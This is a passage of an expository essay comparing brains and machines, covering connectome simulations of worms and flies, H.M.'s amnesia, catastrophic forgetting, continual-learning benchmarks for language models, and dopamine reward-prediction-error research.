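One reason is that a wiring map doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the simulation's connection strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing new connections. The fit improved but remained poor. They also measured mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that can drift to neurons not directly connected to the sender. The wiring predicted the mutants' activity better than that of normal worms, though still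 poorly. Signalling outside synapses therefore explains only part of the mismatch.

For example, when the researchers activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although RID has no direct connections to them. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared.

A simulation based on the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which may be the most useful result for an engineer. The simulation includes only the size and timing of each neuron's effect on the others, with no neuropeptides or receptors. A model can therefore include the effects of chemistry that a wiring map omits, but researchers have to measure those effects in a living animal. The worms in this study were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the measurements possible also made the animals much less active than normal. Randi and colleagues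 add that signalling by drifting neuropeptides may work better in a tiny worm than in a large brain.

Others have since mapped more of the missing signals and built better models. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of which neurons can signal to which by neuropeptide. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a small core group of neurons that control movement. Zhao and colleagues also simulated the worm's body and surroundings, but their simulated brain has only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out. In September 2026, forty years after the first map, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

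### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but some simple models of its brain have predicted its biology surprisingly well. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, predicted from images whether it excites or inhibits, and fixed the other values in advance. When they activated particular sensory neurons in the model, the signals spread to neurons that control feeding and grooming. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive these behaviours. Much of the route from taste to feeding can therefore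 be predicted from the wiring, without modelling the neurons' shapes or most of their chemistry.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the wiring map and found the cells' unknown properties by training the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity matched recordings from real neurons across dozens of experiments. Knowing the circuit's function, in Marr's terms, let them narrow down its possible mechanisms without measuring those properties.

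The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested their models on different tasks. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mainly tried to identify which neurons take part in a few reliable behaviours. A model with inaccurate connection strengths can fail at the worm task and still do well at the fly task.

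### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and began to eat. The company said it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote on X that it had "uploaded a fruit fly".

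Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. The company's researchers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain model, read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and turned it into instructions such as walking forward or turning. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The researchers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and described the visual activity in the video as "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

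*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the blog Preserving Hope, points out that the model has none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that coordinate a real fly's legs. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The connectome may have been useful, but the demonstration couldn't show that. Andregg answered that uploading has different levels. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

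A preprint published in October 2026 includes the comparison that Eon's video lacked. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly. They kept the parameters of Shiu's model unchanged and did not train the network. Two fixed rules linked the network to a body. One used smells and approaching objects to set the activity of sensory neurons, and the other used the activity of leg neurons to set the walking. They placed the simulated fly in nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources in total.

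| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron's connections reassigned to other partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body (the fly's learning centre) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

In the rewired fly, each neuron kept the same number of connections and the same balance of excitation and inhibition. The body and the two rules also stayed the same, so the rules alone can't explain the 95%. This is good evidence that the pattern of connections provides much of what a fly needs to steer towards a smell, even when the neurons are very simple.

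The result tells us more about steering than walking. The rule for the legs turns neural activity into forward steps, so the nerve cord didn't have to generate the stepping itself. The amount of turning also depends directly on the mushroom body's output, so it isn't surprising that the fly got lost without one. When the leg neurons on one side were more active, the simulated fly turned away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

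Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways without the body, using success criteria they had written down beforehand. Seven passed, including one in which sugar activated a neuron that extends the mouthparts and a bitter taste suppressed it. Some failures pointed to specific omissions. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jumping muscle's neuron, because in real flies the two also share an electrical connection that the map leaves out. The signal got through once the researchers added that connection by hand. Other pathways worked only when the rest of the network had some background activity.

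### Mice and the size of the field

Nobody can run the same test on a mouse yet, because there is no complete map of its brain's wiring. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, well under 1% of the brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* reports that computers can now run models of firing neurons on the scale of a brain hemisphere. Such models rest on many assumptions, and they need so much computing power that it is hard to try out alternatives. Being able to run one doesn't show that it contains the right details.

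Slow progress may also reflect how few people do this work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Shiu, who co-wrote the report, also worked on Eon's fly. More money could speed up such a small field considerably, so forty years of limited success with the worm is weaker evidence that emulation is hard than it first appears.

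### How these tests can mislead

A model can behave correctly because somebody tuned it until it did. In *The digital sphinx*, a reply to Eon's claim, researchers at the University of Washington give a deliberately absurd example of this. They connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body through artificial networks, trained those networks by reinforcement learning, and got the fly to walk. Since a worm has no legs, the trained networks must have supplied much of the skill.

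The researchers argued that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's. A reviewer replied that they should have tested this. Other reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the training might have made use of a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Nobody can tell which view is right without testing a version with scrambled wiring. Lappalainen's model was also trained, but it is less open to this objection because it was trained to detect motion and then tested on whether it matched recordings of individual cells.

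Relying on short behaviours is another weakness. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that imitating brief behaviour may be fairly simple, even for a model built entirely from biological data. Brief tests also reveal little about slow processes such as changes in hunger. A real fly responds differently to the same taste when it is hungry, full or ready to lay eggs, and Eon's researchers acknowledge that their model largely lacks such internal states. A simulated fly that never gets hungry may still find food in a short trial, but the trial would not show whether it would stop eating once it had eaten enough.

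The most serious omission from these models, for AI, is learning. A connectome records an animal's connections at one moment, and most of the models keep those connections fixed. Minnick and colleagues instead let a dopamine signal weaken some of the mushroom body's output connections, which made the simulated fly avoid a smell it had previously approached. But in the unadjusted network, any smell activated about 68% of the cells that represent smells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, so training on one smell weakened the response to an unrelated one just as much.

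The researchers fixed this by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength, which they chose because it brought the activity close to the real range. After that, the fly's learning depended much more on which smell it had encountered. A test of whether the fly could reach a smell would not have exposed the fault, because reaching a smell doesn't require telling it apart from others. General intelligence depends on learning new tasks without confusing them with old ones, so a model that passes such a test with fixed connections doesn't show how much biological detail that kind of learning requires.

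## Memory in brains and machines

Like the simulated flies, most language models have connections that stay fixed while they are in use. Developers train a model, freeze its weights and release it. If a user corrects the model during a conversation, the correction is stored in its context window and doesn't change the weights. One man lived for 55 years with a similar limitation after an operation that left most of his knowledge intact but prevented him from adding much to it.

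### What H.M. lost and kept

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., had severe epilepsy that drugs didn't control. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that Scoville had already seen seizures decrease in two women after the operation was done on one side only. H.M.'s seizures eased, but he could hold new information for only about 30 seconds and could no longer turn it into lasting memories. He didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*.

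*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that H.M.'s operation destroyed nearly all of his amygdala but spared roughly the back half of his hippocampus, though nobody established whether the spared part still worked. The damage was therefore both wider and less complete than the common account, in which he simply lost his hippocampus. His case alone can't tie his memory loss to the hippocampus. A later patient, R.B., is better evidence, because a loss of blood supply had damaged little beyond one part of his hippocampus, called CA1, and he too had trouble forming new memories.

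H.M. could still acquire some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. Neuroscientists usually conclude that the brain learns skills and facts separately. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. used spoken instructions every time, so he was relying on facts that he then forgot. The objection is fair, but his brain still retained the improvement from one day to the next without any memory of the practice.

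H.M.'s case offers evidence both for and against the view that general intelligence needs lasting memory. At the age of 44, seventeen years after the operation, he had an IQ of 116, compared with an average of 100. By the late 1960s he had a simple job at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display, but he couldn't tell researchers what the job was or where he did it. He would have passed many tests of reasoning but failed Karpathy's test for an AI system, which is whether one would hire it as an employee.

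H.M. had ordinary memory for his first 27 years, so his IQ doesn't show that intelligence could develop without it. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged, one at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. They couldn't reliably recall the day's events, yet they attended mainstream schools and learned to speak, read and answer factual questions at low-average to average levels. Each had kept part of the hippocampus, which may have helped. Still, people seem able to build up general knowledge with a very poor memory for single events. A machine can also get that knowledge from its initial training. But remote office work also requires learning on the job, and the answer to whether a machine needs this kind of memory for that is close to yes.

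### How one lesson overwrites another

The obvious remedy is to let the model keep training while it works. The trouble is catastrophic forgetting, which a learner with only two weights is enough to demonstrate. Its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0. In lesson A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. Both inputs contribute equally to the error, so training raises both weights to 0.5. In lesson B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. The learner answers 0.5. Only the first weight affected that answer, so training lowers it to 0. When lesson A comes up again, the learner answers 0.5 instead of 1.

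| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, then B, while resisting change | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and B mixed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The learner could store both lessons, as the last row shows. It lost half of lesson A because lesson B contained no information about which changes would damage what it had already learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this kind of forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

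IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three families. The first is replay, in which the learner revisits old examples. If it alternates between A and B after the damage in the second row, its answer to A at the end of each round rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, while B stays correct. The second limits changes to the weights that mattered before. In the example, both weights mattered equally for A, so moderate resistance stops w₁ halfway and leaves both answers slightly wrong. The third adds capacity. A separate weight for lesson B would protect lesson A completely, but the learner would have to identify which lesson it was facing, and it would keep growing with each new lesson.

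### Two learners that train each other

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain can learn new things without losing old knowledge because it has two learning systems. They trained an artificial network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, it learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

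In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus and the cortex each do half of the job. The hippocampus stores an event immediately, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other events. In the two-weight example, this is like having one lesson with the input (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). Neither lesson can overwrite the other, but learning one doesn't help with the other. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, so it can pick up what many experiences have in common, but it has to learn slowly. The hippocampus then replays stored events to the cortex, mixed with others, until the cortex has learned them.

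*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* turns this into a mathematical model in which part of the cortex learns to predict one neuron's activity from the activity of others. A neuron that helps represent "bird", for instance, might come to respond to neurons for wings and flight. Each time the hippocampus reactivates a memory, the cortex gets another training example.

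Researchers have observed replay in rats. As a rat runs along a track, place cells in its hippocampus become active in sequence. When it rests or sleeps, the same cells repeat the sequence in short bursts, about 20 times faster than during the run, according to *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*. In the cortex, replay is five to ten times faster than the original activity. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used stimulation to interrupt the hippocampal bursts in resting rats, which then did worse in a maze than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. So the bursts contribute to learning, though the experiment doesn't show that they do so by training the cortex.

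Other findings make the division of labour less clear. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people can pick up the structure shared by several events within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to take part. The cortex can also learn faster than the theory implied. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food lay at which spot in an arena. The rats then learned new pairs in a single trial and still remembered them after researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. New information that fits what an animal already knows apparently needs little replay.

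The theory's strongest part is its account of the problem, which arises in any learner that stores many lessons in shared weights. Engineers have more freedom in choosing a solution. They need a way to store new material quickly and a way to merge it with the old, but the argument doesn't require two organs, sleep or sequences replayed at 20 times their original speed.

### From a swimming mouse to a receptor

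The mechanism camp would reply that the engineer's version leaves out everything underneath. Spatial memory is where neuroscientists have traced those layers furthest. In a standard test, a mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface, and over many trials it learns to head straight there using landmarks around the room. One level down, its place cells form a map. Below that, synapses between hippocampal neurons change strength. At the bottom is the NMDA receptor, which admits calcium only when the sending neuron releases its neurotransmitter while the receiving neuron is already active. The calcium sets off the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse. As a formula, the rule is roughly

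Δw = η · (sender's activity) · (receiver's activity)

In 1996 Joe Tsien, Patricio Huerta and Susumu Tonegawa bred mice that lacked working NMDA receptors in CA1, so the synapses there no longer strengthened in the usual way. The mice were poor at finding a hidden platform but learned tasks that didn't depend on location. In a companion study, Thomas McHugh and colleagues found that place cells in the same kind of mice still preferred particular spots, but the spots were larger and less distinct, and cells with neighbouring spots fired together less reliably.

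The philosopher Carl Craver made this research a central example in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He treats each layer as part of the one above it. The receptor is part of the synapse's mechanism, the synapse is part of the map's, and the map is part of what lets the mouse navigate. For something to belong to a mechanism, Craver argues, changing it must change the behaviour of the whole, and setting the whole to work must change what the part does. Deleting the receptor impairs navigation, and putting a mouse in a maze activates its place cells.

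Craver's levels are easy to confuse with Marr's, which are three descriptions of one system at the same scale. Craver's test identifies the parts of a mouse's mechanism, but doesn't show whether a machine needs the same mechanism.

Even in mice, one step in the argument linking the receptor to maze learning is weak. In 2012 David Bannerman and colleagues deleted the receptor from CA1 and a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, and the mice learned the hidden-platform task as well as normal ones. But they failed when two identical markers hung over the water and only one showed where the platform was. This suggests that the receptors matter less for storing a map than for choosing between competing memories. The 1996 mice may also have lost receptors in the cortex as they aged, which would help explain why they did worse.

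### What carries a memory and what keeps it from fading

Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, but a memory can last for decades. The enzyme PKMζ keeps synapses strong. In 2024, Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues reported how it might do so for longer than any one molecule survives. A second protein, KIBRA, marks the strengthened synapses and holds PKMζ in place, so fresh molecules can replace old ones as they break down. When the researchers gave mice a drug that separates the two proteins, the mice lost a month-old memory of a place.

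Mice that lack PKMζ from birth can still form lasting memories, apparently because related enzymes take over, and the drugs had no effect on these mice. So even within one species, lasting memory does not depend on this particular molecule. Computers also actively maintain stored information. The main memory of an ordinary computer stores each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so the chip rewrites it more than ten times a second.

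Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues (2015) challenged the idea that strong synapses hold the memory. They gave mice a shock in a particular box and tagged the hippocampal neurons that were active at the time, so that light could later switch them on. They then gave the mice a drug that normally prevents lasting memories by stopping cells from making new proteins. The next day the mice showed little fear of the box. But when light activated the tagged neurons, the mice froze as if they remembered.

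The tagged neurons lacked the stronger synapses found in untreated mice, but they still connected preferentially to tagged neurons in other regions. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses make it possible to retrieve. But light may drive neurons much harder than the sight of a box does, so weak synapses might have been enough to carry a stored memory. Under either explanation, the information is stored in which connections exist or in how strong they are, and an artificial network can store information in both ways.

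Some evidence suggests that single cells store part of a memory. If a signal always comes a fixed fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the right moment, and Purkinje cells in its cerebellum learn to pause their firing at that moment. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues directly stimulated the fibres leading into ferrets' Purkinje cells, so that the input contained no changing pattern to mark the time. The cells still learned to pause at the trained interval, which suggests that they kept time themselves, though many researchers had assumed that the surrounding network did.

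KIBRA's binding to PKMζ would not matter in a material that never decayed. The NMDA receptor's rule and the Purkinje cell's interval still would, because they affect what the animal learns. A network with one fixed weight per connection and no way to track time could not learn the interval. But a programmer can write either the rule or the interval in a line or two of code, and Spieler and colleagues' artificial neuron, whose internal memories fade at different speeds, already has something similar to the interval.

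It is therefore hard to find a molecular detail of memory that a machine would have to copy at the molecular level. If machines do need the brain's algorithm for memory, about one in twenty seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that they must also copy its cells and molecules. The estimate shouldn't be much lower, because these experiments concern places, shocks and blinks, and nobody has traced how a person learns a profession down to synapses.

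### Replay in an Atari player

Engineers have already borrowed algorithmic ideas from memory research. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay. The program stored its latest million frames of play and trained on random samples from them. Without this store, it would have trained on long runs of nearly identical frames, and each run would have shifted the weights in its own direction. The version DeepMind published in 2015 scored about 317 points at Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

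DeepMind's program copied the brain's replay only loosely. According to *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, a rat's replayed sequences tend to start from where the animal is and can run forwards or backwards, whereas DeepMind's program picked moments at random. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so no network had to learn one game after another. In 2017 its researchers trained a single network on ten games, using a method called elastic weight consolidation that slows changes to important weights. The network kept more of what it had learned than it would have with ordinary training, but it did worse than ten separate networks.

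Continual learning methods are now useful in narrow industrial tasks. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested them on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The factory couldn't keep all its old sensor data, so retraining from scratch was often impractical. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as training only on the newest data. Predicting machine faults is far easier than learning an office job, but the result is some evidence that forgetting can be managed without copying the brain.

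### Contexts, notes and weight updates

Language models mostly handle memory without changing their weights. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the context window. Retrieval stores it in a database and copies passages that seem relevant into the context window. An agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, can also write notes or small programs for itself to read later. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

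Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much this helps. They gave systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker, and ran each system both with its accumulated experience and without it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

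A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in context, had the highest gain, 25.4%. In one task, the systems had to answer questions about a database with confusing labels, and the researchers renamed its tables halfway through. Systems often failed by settling on a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

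Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built specially for memory, but their results support this for only some of those systems. With GPT-5.4, a notepad gained 7.8% and an evolving playbook 8.6%, compared with 20.1% for full context. A retrieval system called Mem0 gained 20.2% with the same model, about the same as full context. They didn't test any method that updates the model's weights.

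The results of a larger test are less bad for current systems than they look. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding agent Claude Code, cleared 47.67% of the levels and finished 28 tasks (23%), even with feedback and a second attempt at each level. But a system that fails one level also fails all the levels after it, so a worker with perfect memory and a 70% chance of passing each level would finish only 17% of the tasks (0.7⁵). The researchers acknowledge that they would need to rerun the systems with their memories reset to find out how much retained knowledge contributed.

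*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of notes and weights. In its puzzles, a system has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Twenty-five rules recurred over 200 puzzles, always with a new grid, so the system could reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. Each wrong answer or request for an example used up part of an allowance. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and tested it on new grids for the familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it had never seen. The table shows how much less of the allowance each method used, as a share of what the same system used with its memory wiped.

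| What the system carried forward | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model: its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The same: stored examples | 37% | −1% |
| The same: stored programs, one per rule | 65% | 3% |
| The same: updated weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model: its own notes | 25% | 0% |
| The same: its own notes, with expert advice on what to save | 74% | 7% |

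Only the weight updates clearly helped with new rules, since the 7% in the last row is within the margin of error. The puzzles share a library of basic operations, so good notes could have helped too. The notes often failed for mundane reasons. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the software showed it only six entries at a time and selected them without information about the next puzzle. As a result, the model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

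The weight updates relied on a well-informed teacher, which an ordinary worker lacks. Qwen learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash's replies in situations Qwen had reached itself, and GLM had read expert advice that Qwen never saw. Part of what Qwen learned was how to operate the software, and its trouble with that had been holding it back. But notes by the same teacher didn't measurably improve Qwen's performance on new rules, so good teaching alone doesn't explain the difference. Lenton and colleagues also tried weight updates without a teacher, and those failed. Most of their experiments used fairly small models on the easiest of three sets of puzzles, so stronger models may make better use of notes.

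### Could notes and long contexts be enough?

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, so nearly everything learned on the job has to go into long-term memory. A model can hold far more text in its context window, which could therefore take over part of the role of long-term memory. If a job produces 40,000 tokens of relevant text a day, a window of a million tokens holds 25 working days, and one of 10 million holds about a working year. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have grown about 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. Developers also release new models every few months and can teach each one general lessons through ordinary training, so the system has to remember only what is particular to one workplace.

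*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* applies the comparison between birds and aeroplanes to memory, and suggests that a frozen model with long contexts and good retrieval may be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and in February 2026 he doubted that AI necessarily needs it. Some measurements fit this view. Full context ranked at or near the top in Asawa and colleagues' test. Three agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cut their spending on familiar puzzles by 62 to 72% when they had expert advice on what to save in memory.

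However, length isn't the only limit. In the standard transformer, each token attends to every earlier one, so ten times the text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Asawa and colleagues' systems had their whole history available and still failed to correct mistaken beliefs. The Continual-ARC results suggest a deeper limit, that a system can look up what happened without getting better at the next, different problem. Experts do both, but H.M. with a good diary could only have looked up what happened.

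The first may be enough for many office jobs, because an assistant that remembers a client's preferences and last month's decisions is useful even if its judgement never improves. To learn most tasks that people can, a system would probably need some updates to its weights, though the regular release of new models might supply them. Neither approach requires knowing how PKMζ works.

Weight updates also create a practical problem. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM's own publication that companies trust a model partly because it behaves the same way from day to day, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for each user. Developers could therefore hold back a working method until they could test models that keep changing. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Test results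 published that year fall short of that, but they provide little evidence about unreleased systems. Most of the failures recorded in these tests are in deciding what to keep and when to use it.

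## Motivation in brains and machines

What is worth remembering depends on a system's goals. In animals, motivation rates outcomes as good or bad, selects one goal from many possible ones, and keeps the animal working until it succeeds or the goal is no longer worth the effort.

When a machine does office work, a manager can choose the goal and a programmer can define success. Whether the machine also needs motivation of its own depends on how many such decisions people can make in advance. The question of algorithm is easier to start with, because neuroscientists and AI researchers have shared a theory of reward learning since the 1990s.

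### Learning from surprise

The learner that touched the hot stove adjusted its expectation only after the burn. Temporal-difference learning also uses changes in the learner's own expectations, as Sutskever's chess player does on losing a piece. At each moment the learner calculates a reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γ · V(now) − V(before)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(before) is what the learner expected a moment ago, and V(now) is what it expects from here on. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its earlier expectation by a fraction α of the error:

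V(before) ← V(before) + α · δ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a monkey gets juice worth 10 one step later, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The monkey can't predict the light, so its expectation just beforehand stays at about zero, and the error when the light comes on is 0.9 times the light's learned value. The monkey expects nothing more after the juice, so the error when the juice arrives is 10 minus that learned value.

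| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| After many trials | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The juice then fails to arrive | 10 | 9 | −10 |

Over the trials the error moves from the juice to the light. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave the same way. Before training, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

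The match suggests that brains and programs can implement the same algorithm with completely different mechanisms. The computer scientists who developed temporal-difference learning had borrowed from psychologists' theories of how animals learn, so the two fields did not arrive at the same answer entirely independently.

A later finding about the brain began with AI research. AI researchers had found that programs play Atari games better if they learn the whole range of rewards an action might bring, instead of only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, at DeepMind and Harvard, looked for the same kind of learning in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. Some dopamine neurons fired more even for fairly small rewards, while others fired less unless the reward was large. This would not happen if every neuron compared the reward with the same average.

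This would happen if the neurons gave different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is either 1 or 9, equally often. A neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on an expectation of 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on 7, and one that gives bad surprises three times the weight settles on 3. Together, the neurons' expectations reflect how widely the rewards vary, and Dabney and colleagues could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' responses.

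### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine doesn't signal reward prediction errors. A prediction-error learner uses a cue, such as a light, to predict what will follow. In their account, the animal instead looks back after something important happens, for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. A light that preceded nine out of ten drops of juice was probably a cause if it was on only a tenth of the time, but if it was on nine-tenths of the time, chance alone would explain the match.

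The two accounts make similar predictions in the monkey experiment, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where the predictions differ. In one, mice received sugary drops at random times with no signal, and their dopamine release grew as they gained experience. A simple prediction-error learner's response to each drop shouldn't grow, because the learner adjusts to the average rate of reward.

Other findings from 2022 fit the standard formula badly. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the mice get used to them. Raising or lowering this response with light changed how well the mice later learned to associate the stimulus with something else. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats a signal after the reward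 instead of before it. The rats learned about the signal, but not when the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as it began. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal and doesn't specifically carry value.

The debate has since focused on what happens when a reward also comes without its signal. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that giving rats a free reward weakened their dopamine response to the signal for that particular reward, and that a model based on causes fitted the data better than a standard prediction-error model. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues disagreed in 2025, after a similar experiment in mice. Once their model tracked the time between trials, prediction errors explained the results better than the backward-looking account did. In the formula,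 free juice raises V(before), the expectation before the light comes on, so the error at the light shrinks.

The dispute looks unresolved in 2026, partly because a modeller can reconcile the prediction-error account with conflicting results by changing what the animal is assumed to know about its situation. Prediction error is still the leading account, but the claim that dopamine simply is a prediction error is too strong. The dispute matters less to AI than to neuroscience, because both rules are short enough to program and a developer can use whichever works. The rival rule would become important to AI if it let a machine learn from far fewer examples, which nobody has shown at scale.

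### Wanting food

The formula takes the reward r as given. It doesn't explain why juice is worth 10, or why an animal that expects juice gets up to fetch it.

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they barely moved, stopped eating and drinking, and died unless the researchers gave them a drug that the body turns into dopamine. They could still swallow food put in their mouths. In later experiments from Palmiter's laboratory, mice without dopamine still preferred sugar water to plain water. When given caffeine to get them moving, they could also learn where food was in a maze, but this became clear only after researchers restored their dopamine and the mice went to get the food.

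Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, had already argued from a literature review and a study of animals with depleted dopamine that dopamine makes an animal want a reward, but isn't responsible for the pleasure of having it or for learning to predict it. Their *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* attributes pleasure to smaller and more fragile circuits, and explains addiction as wanting that has grown out of proportion to liking. The mice show that an animal can have much of the knowledge it needs and still starve with food in front of it. They don't prove the theory, because losing dopamine also impairs movement in general.

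Activating certain neurons can also make a mouse eat when its body isn't short of food. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson made AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus of mice, respond to light. When they switched on the light, well-fed mice began to eat within minutes, without any training, and ate more when the light activated more of the neurons.

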